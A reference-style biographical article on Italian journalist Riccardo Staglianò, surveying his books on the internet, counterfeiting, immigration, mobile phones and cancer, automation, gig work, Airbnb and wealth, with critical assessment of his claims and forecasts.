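# Riccardo Staglianò: Career and Books of an Italian Technology and Economics Journalist

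## Early journalism and teaching, from the 1990s to the early 2000s

Riccardo Staglianò (born Viareggio, Tuscany, 1968) is an Italian journalist who writes about technology, work and the distribution of wealth. As of 2026, he is a correspondent for *Il Venerdì*, the weekly magazine of the Rome daily *la Repubblica*. His Italian title, *inviato*, means a senior staff reporter sent out for long pieces, both in Italy and abroad. He has published books since 1997. The two most recent, according to Festival dell'Economia's speaker biography *Riccardo Staglianò* (2026), are *Hanno vinto i ricchi* ("The Rich Have Won", 2024) and *Tassare i milionari* ("Taxing Millionaires", 2026), both published by Einaudi. The second argues for a small tax on the wealth, rather than the income, of the richest 0.1%, according to Heos.it's notice of the book, *Tassare i milionari* (2026).

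Eugenio Scalfari and his partners launched la Repubblica in January 1976 as a paper of the left, which they then called a "newspaper-party". Its average circulation in May 2023 was about 151,000 copies. Il Venerdì ("Friday"), which covers news, politics and culture, followed in October 1987 and had a circulation of about 523,000 in 2010. By July 2026, la Repubblica had a new publisher, the Greek magnate Theodore Kyriakou, and an interim editor, Stefano Cappellini, in place of Mario Orfeo, as Iannaccone (2026) reported in *Il "governo tecnico" di Kyriakou*.

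### From Reset to the Gates biography

Staglianò came to the internet as a translator. In 1994, in his mid-twenties, he was translating Nicholas Negroponte's column in the American technology magazine *Wired* for *Reset*, an Italian monthly. Negroponte was the founding director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Al posto tuo*, Staglianò (2016) remembers *Reset* as a very learned magazine "for collectors" and says he owes it a great deal. It is unclear what he had studied before then, since neither the festival biographies nor his own account of these years mentions a degree or any training in journalism.

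Three years later the Milan publisher Feltrinelli brought out his *Circo Internet: Manuale critico per il nuovo millennio* ("Internet Circus: A Critical Manual for the New Millennium"). Staglianò later joked that it was a little book with a pretentious subtitle. But he recalls that in those years his whole professional life consisted of asking what the web was doing to the world around him.

He then worked from New York for *Reset* and wrote about new technology for the Milan daily Corriere della Sera. Festival della Mente's speaker biography, *Riccardo Staglianò*, places both jobs before his move to la Repubblica but gives no years. He also co-founded *Caffè Europa*, an online-only cultural magazine.

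Staglianò's next dated book after *Circo Internet* is *Bill Gates: Una biografia non autorizzata* ("An Unauthorised Biography", 2000), on the Microsoft co-founder, also published by Feltrinelli. Spila (2001), who interviewed him for *Scrivere per il Web* ("Writing for the Web"), introduced him as a writer and journalist who dealt mainly with new media and had published several books on the internet before the one on Gates.

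### Roma Tre and the future of the online newspaper

By the time of that interview, Staglianò was also teaching online journalism and a course called "Teoria e tecniche dei nuovi media" (theory and techniques of new media) at Roma Tre University.

Festival della Mente and Festival dell'Economia both date Staglianò's teaching from 2000 to 2010, but their biographies are worded so similarly that they probably come from one text. Spila describes him as already teaching the course on 19 December 2001, which is consistent with a start in 2000 but doesn't prove it, and which rules out the 2002 starting date given elsewhere. Neither festival gives his department or academic rank, so it is unclear whether he held a permanent post or taught on a contract alongside his newspaper work.

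The interview itself is short, but it shows what he thought about online news while he was teaching it. Andrea Spila asked him about a study that Stanford University had carried out with the Poynter Institute, an American school of journalism, and published in May 2000. Staglianò gave its results as follows:

- 92% of regular readers of online newspapers looked first at headlines and articles;
- 64% were drawn to the photographs;
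- about two in ten looked at the fact boxes and charts.

He said this was bad news for designers who had bet on animation and special effects, especially those made with Flash and Shockwave, two programs then common on celebrities' home pages and in online games. People had been saying that an online newspaper differed from a printed one because it could carry sound and moving images. If readers went to the text first, that difference mattered much less than people had assumed.

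Staglianò himself raised the objection that readers might be passing over pictures because those on the web were poor and slow to load, a view held by Steve Outing, an American commentator on online journalism. If so, the preference for text would fade as connections improved. Staglianò called this an alibi that would not last much longer, because broadband was arriving. He expected text to remain dominant even then. He thought the quality of the writing would decide which newspaper people read, and the hard part for online journalists would be building other kinds of information into the text.

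The study observed readers when connections were slow, so its figures fit Outing's explanation as well as Staglianò's. Staglianò added a forecast, which he presented as his own opinion.

In 2002 the Rome publisher Carocci brought out Staglianò's *Giornalismo 2.0*, which covers the beginnings of online journalism in the United States in detail. Most of that history was then less than ten years old. In the early 1990s American newspapers published their first digital editions through commercial networks such as Prodigy, CompuServe and America Online, which sold subscribers access to a closed set of services. The *San Jose Mercury News* went further than most with its 1993 edition, which let readers search an archive going back to 1985 and email the paper.

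### What he praised and what he missed

Spila asked about how people read on a screen, and the question of who would pay for the text did not come up. In the prologue to *Al posto tuo* ("In Your Place"), his 2016 book arguing that the web and robots are taking people's jobs, Staglianò counts that question among the things he had been slow to see.

Staglianò acknowledges that if life has gone fairly well for him, it is largely because of the internet, and because he noticed early how big a change it was and wrote about it before others did. He likes to think that he was never too gullible, but he was delighted by last-minute flights on Expedia, discounted books from Amazon, music from Napster (where users copied each other's songs for free), an endless free newsstand and the first online university courses. For a long time he saw only the good side of the internet.

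He had missed that each of these benefits threatened an existing industry. Cheap online flights had something to do with the closing of travel agencies, and cheap books with the troubles of neighbourhood bookshops. Record shops became rare, newspapers suddenly struggled to balance their books, and universities could expect harder times. He worked in two of these five industries, as a newspaper journalist throughout and as a university teacher for about ten years, so he was welcoming changes that put both of his employers at risk.

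He blames an "ideology of free" that he, like everyone else, had fallen for, and he contrasts what people save as consumers with what they lose as citizens. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had given him the example of people who enjoy free music and are then scandalised when a friend in an orchestra runs out of funding.

When he looked into it, he also began to worry that online markets tend to be winner-takes-all, with a single firm getting nearly all the customers. Google, he notes, had over 90% of searches, and its rivals competed for the rest. His other worry was that the web lets very few people serve enormous numbers, which eliminates mostly middle-class jobs. His examples are a lecturer who can teach 100,000 students alone, and Instagram, which he says served 300 million users with thirteen employees.

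The Instagram figure is wrong because it combines numbers from two different dates. The company had thirteen employees when Facebook agreed to buy it in April 2012, but only about 30 million users. It reached 300 million at the end of 2014, when it was part of a much larger firm. Thirteen people is still a tiny staff for 30 million users, so the argument holds, although the number of users per employee was a tenth of what the figure implies.

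The story as a whole also calls for some caution, because Staglianò wrote it some twenty years after the events to open a book against the thing he had once praised, and a convert's story suits that purpose. The list of pleasures is not a summary of *Circo Internet*, since it includes Napster, which only appeared in 1999, two years after that book. He had also already put the word "critical" in the book's subtitle. He says that he cannot pinpoint when he began to notice the drawbacks, and he did not turn against the technology altogether. In 2016 he still described himself as substantially an enthusiast, and his new book as the criticism of a man in love.

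## Reporting for la Repubblica and books on immigration and counterfeiting, to 2015

Staglianò published at least five books between 2006 and 2012. The last was about a technology, while the earlier books were about counterfeit goods and immigrants' work. He researched the earlier books largely by travelling and talking to people.

It is unclear when he joined la Repubblica after his work in New York. The earliest firm date for his work at the magazine Il Venerdì is 25 November 2008, when *Do Chinese immigrants ever die?* (D. C. P., 2008), a review of one of his books, described him as a journalist there. He may have started years earlier. He also wrote for the newspaper's website, where he had a blog.

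### Following a fake from Guangdong to Naples

In *L'impero dei falsi* ("The Empire of Fakes", Laterza, 2006), Staglianò starts from the claim that counterfeits make up 7% of world trade. He argues that if this is true, somebody should try to understand the business beyond the official version, and that the only way to do so is to go and look.

For *L'impero dei falsi*, Staglianò set out to trace a counterfeit from its origin to its buyer. He went first to China, to learn who does what, how, and with whose help. Then he went to Naples, because most of the suspect Chinese goods enter Italy there. The route in the book runs from a remote village in Guangdong, a manufacturing province in southern China, to the historic centre of any Italian city.

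Following one route is a good way to learn how the trade works, but not to measure its size. Staglianò starts from the 7% figure, which he did not measure himself.

### The rumour that the Chinese never die

Two years later he published *I cinesi non muoiono mai* ("The Chinese Never Die", 2008), a book about Chinese residents of Italy. He wrote it with Raffaele Oriani, a journalist on *Io Donna*, Corriere della Sera's women's weekly. Chiarelettere, a Milan house that specialises in investigative journalism, published it and all of Staglianò's other books from then until 2012.

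The title comes from a rumour. Chinese families in Italy supposedly report no deaths and hand the dead person's passport to a newcomer, and nobody notices because "they all look the same". It was one of several such stories, and D. C. P.'s review sets some of them against what the responsible authorities had found:

- People said that the Chinese could not speak Italian, but according to the Ministry of Education they were the most diligent students on Italian courses for adult immigrants.
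- Important newspapers had written that Chinese restaurants cooked St Bernard puppies, but the Milan health authorities had not found even "a trace or a suspicion" of it.

D. C. P. mentions no similar check on the passports, but the ages of Italy's Chinese residents largely explain the rumour. Gothic Network, an online magazine that reviewed the authors' next book, quotes figures from it. Italy had about 2,000 Chinese residents in 1980 and more than 150,000 by 2009, 98% of them under sixty. Only roughly 3,000 were sixty or older, so few Italians would have come across a Chinese funeral even if every family reported every death. The figures remove the main reason for suspecting that passports were reused, though they don't prove that none were.

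Oriani and Staglianò travelled from Bagnolo Piemonte, in the north-west, to Matera in the south, by way of Milan, Prato, Rome and Naples. They also consulted sinologists, sociologists and cultural mediators. In Piedmont they found Chinese stonecutters who had revived the local stone trade. In the rice fields around Vercelli, farmers had turned to Chinese workers for weeding, and an agronomist called Wang had introduced black rice. Chiara Romagnoli, who reviewed the book for the Italian news agency AGI, also highlighted a dispute at Arese, near Milan, because it contradicts the idea that Chinese workers never make demands. The workers won a large pay rise and a lighter workload in spring 2008, after two months of protest over holidays and overtime.

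Romagnoli also describes how people who could not get a bank loan raised money at wedding banquets, where each guest gave the couple a sum that was rarely below €500. A register of every gift then served as a guarantee for future favours or loans. Most of the Chinese who worked abroad wanted capital to start a business, and many had succeeded. According to D. C. P., the Chinese were 5% of the foreigners in Italy but owned one in seven of the foreign businesses. The founder of Giupel, a clothing brand in Prato, was the first Chinese member of Confindustria, the Italian employers' federation.

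All this is a good answer to the complaint that the Chinese were stealing Italians' jobs, at least in the quarries and rice fields. It is a weaker answer to centre-right politicians, including the economy minister Giulio Tremonti, who blamed China for the crisis in Italian textiles. Competition from factories in China could hurt Italian textile firms no matter how useful Chinese immigrants were in Vercelli.

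The authors admired the people they met. They compared the experience to looking into a distorting mirror, in which Italians appeared fat, lazy and frightened while the immigrants still had the energy of Italy in the 1950s. But D. C. P. also reports that an immigrant might owe €20,000 to the relative who had arranged the journey, or work unpaid for three years instead. Three years without wages is close to debt bondage, so some of the immigrants whose energy the authors admired may have had no choice but to work that hard.

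Both reviewers liked the book. Romagnoli praised the authors' patience and attention, and D. C. P. called it "very sensitive". D. C. P.'s review wasn't entirely independent, because it appeared on the website of Reset Dialogues on Civilizations, an offshoot of the magazine Staglianò had worked for.

*Miss Little China* (2009), a book with a DVD, continued the work. Oriani and Staglianò made it with Cremona and De Cecco, and took the title from a beauty contest for Chinese women in Italy. In it, the immigrants speak for themselves, mostly at home on the outskirts of Venice, Brescia, Prato and Rovigo. Gothic Network's reviewer was struck by how much they resembled the Italians who had once emigrated to the Little Italies abroad, and asked how a nation of emigrants could have forgotten its past.

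The same review reports that poor Italian kept many of these people out of bookshops and cinemas, a less cheerful picture than the ministry's praise for diligent students. It also quotes a girl who wants holidays and refuses to live as her parents did, "always and only work". If she was typical, Italy could not count on the first generation's willingness to work long hours to last.

### Twenty-four hours of immigrant labour

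In 2010 Staglianò extended the argument to immigrants in general. *Grazie: Ecco perché senza gli immigrati saremmo perduti* ("Thank You: Why We Would Be Lost Without Immigrants") has 24 chapters, one for each hour of the day, and each covers a job that Italians had largely left to foreigners. Its subjects include lorry drivers, carers, bricklayers, bakers, nurses, priests, footballers and prostitutes.

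According to Monegato (2011), in *L'infezione razziale*, an academic review, Staglianò wanted to show that Italians depended on immigrants every day and to provide figures for what immigrants contributed to the economy, two aims he himself called "immodest". He preferred to appeal to readers' financial interests rather than their emotions because he hoped to avoid the ideological quarrel over immigration.

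*Sullo scaffale* (2010), a review page in the magazine Libertàcivili, summarises the economic case. Immigrants produced about 10% of Italy's wealth, paid more in taxes than they received in services, and in effect guaranteed Italians' pensions. Italians were living longer and having fewer children, so without more immigration the pension and tax systems would become unbalanced.

The point about pensions is right for the short term. Italy pays today's pensions largely out of today's contributions, so young foreign workers help immediately. But they will eventually claim pensions too, so the relief will last only if enough new workers follow them.

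Staglianò also asks what would happen if immigrants stopped working, for example if Tunisian fishermen at Mazara del Vallo, in Sicily, left their nets on board or South American nurses stopped giving out medicines. A sudden halt would certainly cause chaos. The effects over several years are less clear, because employers could raise wages and some Italians might take the jobs. Immigrants held a strike in March 2010, but Monegato says that only a few thousand people took part, far too few to test the idea.

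Both reviewers approve of the book but disagree about its use of statistics. Libertàcivili praises Staglianò for relying on people's stories instead of cold statistics, while Monegato describes about 200 pages packed with statistics.

*Grazie* counts the money that immigrants' work saves Italians as a reason for gratitude. The weakness of this argument is that the work saves money partly because it is badly paid. Six years later, in *Al posto tuo*, Staglianò was much more suspicious of what people save as consumers.

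### Mobile phones and cancer

According to the library catalogue Bibliorete, Staglianò also wrote *Toglietevelo dalla testa* ("Get It Out of Your Head"), which Chiarelettere published in 2012. Its subtitle translates as "mobile phones, tumours and everything the lobbies don't say". So four years before *Al posto tuo*, he was already accusing a technology industry of hiding the harm it did, though to people's health rather than their jobs.

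In *Quel tumore è per l'abuso di cellulare* ("That Tumour Comes from Overusing the Mobile"), published on la Repubblica's website on 18 October 2012, Staglianò reported on Innocente Marcolini, a manager who had spent five or six hours a day on mobile and cordless phones for twelve years. Marcolini developed a tumour on the trigeminal nerve, in the face, and could no longer work. INAIL, the public insurer for workplace injuries, refused him a disability pension. An appeal court in Brescia ruled in his favour in December 2009, and the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, upheld that ruling in October 2012.

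Staglianò quoted Marcolini, who said the decision proved that the waves were harmful, and Angelo Levis, a retired professor of environmental mutagenesis at Padua. Levis was following seven similar cases, hoped to build a class action and accused some scientists of denying the evidence. Staglianò quoted no scientist who doubted the link. He presented the judgment as establishing that heavy phone use was one cause of the tumour, and complained that the health minister, Renato Balduzzi, had not acted on official advice of November 2011, which was to promote earphones for everyone and limit children's calls to cases of need.

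The advice supported his argument better than the judgment did. Earphones are cheap, and a government can reasonably recommend them before anyone has proved a danger. The Court of Cassation's ruling made the pension final, but it added nothing to what was known about phones, because that court checks how lower courts have applied the law and does not weigh the scientific evidence again.

The article itself contains a reason for doubt. Staglianò quotes a health ministry letter about the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which in 2011 had classified radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". According to the letter, IARC had found limited evidence of a link with malignant brain tumours and tumours of the acoustic nerve, and inadequate evidence for all other kinds. Marcolini's tumour was on a different nerve,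 and Microwave News, a newsletter on non-ionizing radiation, reported that it was benign.

Later research has mostly gone against the book's claim. A review for the WHO covered 63 papers from 1994 to 2022. According to *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* (2025), the reviewers found no increased risk of brain tumours, acoustic nerve tumours or tumours of the pituitary and salivary glands, and the risk of the most studied tumours did not rise with years of use or total hours of calls. The 2025 paper criticises the WHO's reviews, but one of its main objections, that the reviewers left out most of the relevant studies, applies to a separate review of oxidative stress in cells.

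Cancer registries provide a second kind of evidence. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer* (2025), a Spanish study, points out that nearly everybody uses a mobile phone, so even a small added risk would produce many extra tumours, which the registries should show. In the United States, however, *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* (2025) found that rates of most brain tumours stayed level from 2000 to 2021, including in the parts of the head that absorb the most radiation from a phone. Benign tumours increased slightly, probably because doctors were scanning more heads and finding growths that caused no symptoms. The study does not completely rule out a weak effect on these benign tumours.

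Some researchers still disagree. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, accept that phones are unlikely to start brain tumours, because these take around 30 years to develop and nearly all the patients studied must already have had one when they first used a phone. They propose instead that phones make existing tumours grow faster, so people fall ill younger. Their proposal is a model, and a large effect of that kind should have raised rates among younger Americans, which stayed level.

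The IARC has not changed its classification of "possibly carcinogenic", but the evidence that phones cause brain tumours is weaker now than when Staglianò wrote the book. According to EMF-Portal, a database of research on electromagnetic fields, an advisory group recommended a new assessment in the second half of the 2025–2029 period. In July, IARC (2026) listed its next two meetings, for November 2026 and October 2027, and both are on other subjects.

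He continued to write about the politics of cancer research. On 28 February 2014 Il Venerdì ran his four-page profile of Paolo Boffetta, an Italian epidemiologist at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The headline called Boffetta the scientist who "forgives" diesel and dioxin, which suggests that the piece was critical and shared the theme of the book's subtitle, experts whose conclusions suit an industry.

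### The TEDx programmes

Festival della Mente's biography of Staglianò calls him the "curator of three TEDx talks in 2011, 2012 and 2015". TEDx events are local conferences that independent organisers run under licence from TED, the American lecture organisation. A curator normally chooses the speakers for a whole event, so he probably curated three events rather than three talks. The biography doesn't name the cities or speakers.

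## Books on automation and platform work, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 the Turin publisher Einaudi released *Al posto tuo: Così web e robot ci stanno rubando il lavoro* ("In Your Place: How the Web and Robots Are Stealing Our Jobs"), in which Staglianò extends his second thoughts about the internet to employment. He argues that machines are now taking office and professional jobs as well as manual ones, so people who lose their jobs have no other kind of work to move into.

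Ploughs put farm labourers out of work, but they also made the country richer, and that wealth paid for the factories that hired the labourers. Later, people who lost factory jobs moved into services. Staglianò thinks that workers can no longer move to a new sector in this way, because machines that once replaced only physical labour now replace mental work too. Somebody who loses a factory job may find that an algorithm already answers the phones at the call centre. Economists use the term "technological unemployment" for job losses that occur when machines or software replace workers faster than new work appears.

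He included doctors, lawyers, financial analysts, professors and fellow journalists among those at risk. He expected two American products to reach Italy after a delay: IBM's Watson, which was advising cancer doctors in New York, and the news-writing software of Narrative Science, a Chicago firm. Watson was a bad example, because it disappointed doctors and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022. He was more accurate about journalism, though the software that now writes passable news copy is quite different from Narrative Science's.

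According to the back cover of *Al posto tuo*, the cheaper machines become, the more expensive people seem by comparison. IRPET, Tuscany's institute for economic planning, reprinted that text in *Presentazione del volume Al posto tuo* (2016) for a launch in Florence on 7 June 2016. Tuscany's president, Enrico Rossi, closed the event.

### The ticket clerks at Termini

Staglianò took about a dozen flights to research the book, but he opens it at Termini, Rome's main railway station, where 16 of the 24 ticket counters were left. The railway company, Trenitalia, told him it now had 104 self-service machines there. A machine issues about 500 tickets a day, compared with about 200 per shift for a clerk. It costs some tens of thousands of euros, including maintenance, while a clerk costs at least twice as much every year.

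Suppose a ticket machine costs €30,000 and runs every day, while a clerk costs €60,000 a year and works 220 shifts. In a year the machine issues 182,500 tickets and the clerk 44,000, at about 16 cents a ticket for the machine and €1.36 for the clerk. The machine would be eight times cheaper even if Trenitalia scrapped it after a year. The €30,000 is a guess, but it doesn't affect the ratio, because Staglianò gives the clerk's cost as a multiple of the machine's.

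The same figures make it hard to believe that the machines simply replaced the clerks. If the 104 machines averaged 500 tickets each, they issued 52,000 a day. With two shifts at each counter, the old 24 counters could have issued only 9,600 a day, including 3,200 from the eight that closed. Seven machines could have issued those 3,200. Either Termini's machines sold far fewer tickets than the average, or most of their sales had never gone through those counters.

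Trenitalia said the clerks had come out of their glass booths to work "in direct contact" with customers, but an official of the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union, said they had retired and nobody had replaced them. Staglianò adds that the same official thought the station had only a quarter as many machines as it really had.

Neither of them described a dismissal. Staglianò predicted that dismissals would come, but if the union official was right, the losers so far were younger people whom Trenitalia never hired. That kind of loss is easy to miss because nobody receives a dismissal letter. Staglianò made a similar point at a festival that year, where, according to Festival della Mente's *That place is gone* (2016), he asked when people had last bought a train ticket at a counter or set foot in a bank. Each customer gains a little convenience, and together they eliminate the jobs.

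### Thirteen employees

The argument also covers winner-takes-all markets, which had come to worry Staglianò. Serving an extra user online costs a firm almost nothing, and people tend to join the service that others already use, so a small lead can grow into a near-monopoly. He thinks this has made economic inequality much worse because the profits go to a few owners.

His example is Instagram. The figures of thirteen employees and 300 million users come from different years, as the dates in Luckerson's *Here's Proof That Instagram Was One of the Smartest Acquisitions Ever* (2016) and Lorenzetti's *Instagram leaves Twitter in the dust with 300 million active users* (2014) show.

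In his slides for a lecture, Staglianò compared Instagram's thirteen employees with the number 140,000. He did not label the larger number, but it is almost certainly Kodak's workforce at its peak, a comparison that Jaron Lanier had popularized. The comparison is unfair because Kodak's workers made film, paper and cameras, while Instagram relied on phones and networks that other companies' employees had built.

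Instagram's history supports his argument better than its staff numbers do, because it was a newcomer that grew quickly enough to worry the leading firm, which then bought it.

### The forecasts and what happened

The slides come from a lecture at the Università Cattolica, the Catholic university based in Milan. They carry no date, but they cite a newspaper report of May 2016. Four of the figures in them are forecasts:

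- 47%, with no source;
- 5 million jobs by 2020, from the World Economic Forum;
- 7 million jobs by 2025, from the consultancy McKinsey;
- 15 million jobs, from Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England.

Staglianò's slides don't give a country for any of these figures, which measure different things. The 47% is almost certainly the share of American jobs that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated in 2013 to be at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The Forum predicted a net loss of jobs across fifteen large economies. Haldane was talking about British jobs at risk and set no deadline. A job "at risk" is one that a machine could do, not one that somebody has already lost.

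The 47% figure also depends heavily on method. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers do and put the American share at about 9%. Costa (2024), in *Il lavoro nella transizione digitale e robotica*, cites them for the view that machines will mainly take over repetitive and standardised tasks.

The forecast for 2020 was wrong. The United States, one of the fifteen economies the Forum covered, added about nine million jobs between the start of 2016 and the pandemic. Britain had about 31 million people in work when Haldane spoke in late 2015 and about 34 million in 2025. Over roughly the same period, Italy's unemployment rate fell from nearly 12% to about 6%. In *Anche i robot vogliono il reddito di base*, Ciccarelli (2016) cited another of the book's forecasts, that self-driving lorries would put 3.5 million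 people out of work, and called such predictions suggestive but still to be verified. Driverless lorries began commercial runs in Texas only in 2025.

Call centres, which Staglianò had named himself, have not emptied either. The industry still employs well over a million people in the Philippines alone.

In 2016 Ciccarelli expected work to survive automation, though he thought the new jobs would be few, badly paid and without protection. It is still unclear whether work will survive, because the two decades in Frey and Osborne's forecast run until 2033 and software can now do much office work that no program could do in 2016.

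Staglianò also relied on the "Great Decoupling", a pattern in which productivity and employment rose together until about 2000, and then productivity kept rising while employment stalled. Gosetti (2018) quotes the passage in *Guardare "dentro" il lavoro*. Productivity growth in the United States and Italy was weak through most of the 2010s, however. If machines had been replacing workers quickly, each remaining worker's output should have risen sharply. The financial crisis caused a good deal of the stall in employment, and American employment was already recovering when the book came out.

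One slide relevant to the claim that there is no next sector puts the share of workers in *companies* born after 2000 at 0.5%. This looks like a slip for *industries* that did not exist before 2000, a figure that Frey and a colleague had published for the United States. The difference is large, because a restaurant that opened in 2005 is a new company in an old industry. Even the corrected figure does not prove the claim, since displaced workers can also move into old industries that are growing, such as health care.

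Near the end of the book, Staglianò quotes a 1950 warning by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, that automation would cause unemployment that made the 1930s look like a joke. Two decades of very high employment soon followed, so the quotation is weak support for the claim that the warning is true this time.

### Remedies and rival explanations

Staglianò thinks stopping the technology would be impossible and undesirable. He wants people to take control of it, and one slide reads "serve la politica" ("we need politics"). This is more an attitude than a programme, and the most concrete measure he discusses is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He is wary of the version popular in Silicon Valley, observing that its supporters there like the idea as long as Silicon Valley doesn't pay for it, and that some libertarians would abolish all federal aid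 to fund it. Ciccarelli is keener on basic income, which he sees as a way of taking money from the financial bubble around the new economy, though he too denies that it is a complete solution.

Gosetti, writing about this book and *Lavoretti* together, wanted reliable data before choosing between people who predict the end of work and people who expect new jobs to appear as before. He also rejected the idea that technology has fixed effects, and asked instead how employers use it and who has the power to decide. This fits Staglianò's remark that the web and robots aren't natural disasters like earthquakes, but it fits poorly with the back cover, which says the machines themselves "run too fast".

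The sociologist Antonio Casilli went further in an interview with Ciccarelli (2020), describing automation as a promise that, like Godot, never arrives, and that serves to discipline workers. He argued that artificial intelligence relies on millions of people who do small, hidden tasks online. He was right about the hidden workers, but "never" was too strong, since machines were already selling tickets at Termini.

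### Lavoretti

By 2018 Staglianò had turned from job losses to bad jobs. The title of *Lavoretti: Così la "sharing economy" ci rende tutti più poveri* ("How the 'Sharing Economy' Makes Us All Poorer") means "little jobs", his term for gig work, the small paid tasks that a platform assigns, usually without an employee's rights. "Sharing economy" was the fashionable name for services such as Uber and Airbnb, which match buyers and sellers through an app. Staglianò (2018) calls that name a dangerous linguistic fraud, because the platform's owner takes a commission on every job and little is shared. He contrasts Travis Kalanick of Uber, who made seven billion dollars in about five years, with Uber drivers who slept in car parks near San Francisco airport to get the best fares.

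He begins by answering two objections he kept hearing at talks about *Al posto tuo*. The first was that technology has taken jobs since the industrial revolution, yet people still eat, drink and enjoy themselves. He replies that the new element is machine learning, in which software improves by itself from examples, together with the enormous amount of data people now produce online. Google Translate, for example, went from ridiculous to surprisingly accurate after taking in billions of pages by the European Union's official translators, whose work thus trained their competitor.

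He then lists rich and famous people who were worried, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Gates had proposed taxing robots. AGI explained the reasoning in *Se anche Bill Gates vuole una tassa sui robot* (2017): the state taxes a person's work, so it should still collect something when a robot does the same work. Staglianò mentions the tax as a sign of how serious the problem is, but doesn't work out how it would operate. It would be difficult to apply at Termini, for example, because travellers also bought tickets on a phone app, and it is hard to say whether an app is a robot.

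In his last reply, he cites Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, for the claim that wages fell after 1770 and took sixty or seventy years to start growing again. Other historians agree that growth took decades but not that wages fell. Robert Allen has estimated that between 1780 and 1840 output per British worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%. Two generations of workers still gained little, so the warning to politicians stands. But this evidence is about pay, and it shows that workers can lose out for decades while jobs exist, so it supports *Lavoretti* better than *Al posto tuo*.

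The second objection was that the United States had full employment, so nobody could have stolen the jobs. The earlier book is more vulnerable to this objection than to the first. The subject of *Lavoretti* suggests an answer: official figures count people as employed even if they have only a few hours of badly paid work. But this answer replaces the claim that work is running out with a more modest one about the quality of work.

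*Piattaforme di lavoro (e di lotta)* (Staglianò, 2024), a chapter that reuses a passage of *Lavoretti* word for word, describes how Uber works for its drivers. The driver pays for the car, petrol, maintenance and insurance, and bears the risk of a day without customers. Uber supplies the app and takes 25% of each fare. Passengers supervise drivers without pay by rating them from 1 to 5, and a driver whose average falls below 4.7 can lose access to the app. Drivers therefore have to seem cheerful all the time, and Staglianò remarks that even a little sadness has become a luxury for them.

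He also reports that only 4% of drivers still work for Uber a year after they start, and concludes that those who try it don't like it. But some may have wanted only temporary work, and the figure doesn't distinguish them from drivers who left because they disliked the job.

He also complains about tax. Uber passed income from one Dutch subsidiary to another as royalties, which left little to tax. If platforms pay little tax and no pension contributions, he asks, who will pay for drivers' care in old age?

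He stresses a legal remedy. In 2016 a London tribunal ruled that two Uber drivers were not self-employed and had some employee rights, and the British Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2021. That October, an Italian court awarded €10,000 each to 44 couriers who had worked for as little as €3 and lost their tips. The European Union then proposed to treat most platform workers as employees. In 2024 it adopted a weaker directive that leaves much of the detail to national governments, which have until 2 December 2026 to put it into law.

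Staglianò welcomed the proposal but doubted that employee status was the only way to protect couriers, because several he knew liked choosing when to work. He did not name an alternative.

Codeluppi (2018), in *Lavoretti. Perché la share economy ci rende più poveri*, agreed with almost all of the book's argument. He accepted that the services benefit each customer but damage society in the long run, and found it curious that people had accepted the change so passively. Staglianò's examples of unions that paid for lawsuits and won suggest that people hadn't been so passive.

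### Airbnb and the cities

*L'affittacamere del mondo* ("The World's Landlord", 2020) is about Airbnb alone, and its subtitle is a question about whether the company is "our salvation or the ruin of cities". Acrimonia's *Dalle stelle alle stanze* lists the hosts' views, the hoteliers' worries and tax among its subjects.

In *L'affittacamere del mondo*, Staglianò (2020) is sympathetic to how Airbnb started. Brian Chesky and Joe Gebbia, two young designers in San Francisco, had $1,000 in the bank and owed $1,150 in rent, so they put three airbeds in their living room and charged $80 a night. He thinks most hosts still rent out space to cover their monthly expenses, and they don't get rich from it. The average Italian host earned €2,284 in 2017, or about €190 a month.

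He is much harder on a manifesto that Chesky published in 2014, which promised a "shared city" with thriving local shops, a sense of community and less waste. Staglianò goes through it phrase by phrase and rejects every sentence. His best points are that San Francisco landlords had evicted tenants to let to tourists, and that agencies now handled check-in and cleaning, so guests might never meet a host. Others are misdirected, because they concern problems that have more to do with Amazon than Airbnb. He answers the promise about shops with almost 9,000 American closures in 2017, which he blames on online shopping, and the promise about wasted space with London's delivery traffic.

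Portland, Oregon, is a better test of Airbnb's good faith. In 2014 the company agreed to collect the city's 14% lodging tax but did not hand over the hosts' identities. A city commissioner later announced legal orders to find out who was really paying. By the summer of 2019 Portland had decided to require a city permit for anyone letting a home this way.

Airbnb kept growing in Italy after the book appeared. Il Giornale dell'Architettura's *Come Airbnb ridisegna le città italiane* (2026) counts 750,000 homes and rooms active on the platform in 2024, 52% more than in 2017. Rome and Milan had the most, and the housing shortage is also worst in large cities. That overlap fits Staglianò's argument, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage Airbnb caused, because tourists and tenants both want to be in big cities.

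The journalist Cristina Nadotti and the researcher Sarah Gainsforth see short lets as the last stage of older housing policies that favoured ownership and turned homes into financial assets, according to *Turismo di massa e affitti brevi, due ricercatrici* (Ambrosi, 2025). If they are right, a permit like Portland's could return some flats to tenants but would not change those policies.

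## Books on wealth and recent journalism, 2022 to 2026

After two books on platforms, Staglianò wrote about their owners in *Gigacapitalisti* (Einaudi, 2022). The title is his word for the few technology entrepreneurs, such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, who hold extreme wealth and power. He toured Italy with the book, and a chart of European wages he showed on stage led to *Hanno vinto i ricchi* (2024), which starts from what Italian workers had lost. *Tassare i milionari* (2026) is about what the rich should pay in tax.

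### The owners

Staglianò says in the prologue to *Hanno vinto i ricchi* that he wrote *Gigacapitalisti* to denounce an "obscene" concentration of wealth, and therefore of power, in a small fraternity of entrepreneurs. He also wanted to describe their way of thinking, which he finds worrying. Einaudi has put the prologue online.

He spoke on the subject in 2022 at Festival della Mente, in the Ligurian town of Sarzana. According to the festival's programme note for the talk, *Digital sultans* (2022), Bezos and Musk were looking for a "plan B" for human life in space, though it might be easier if people paid taxes on Earth. The note also compares Facebook to a country with as many people as China and India combined, whose ruler consults a board of directors instead of a parliament.

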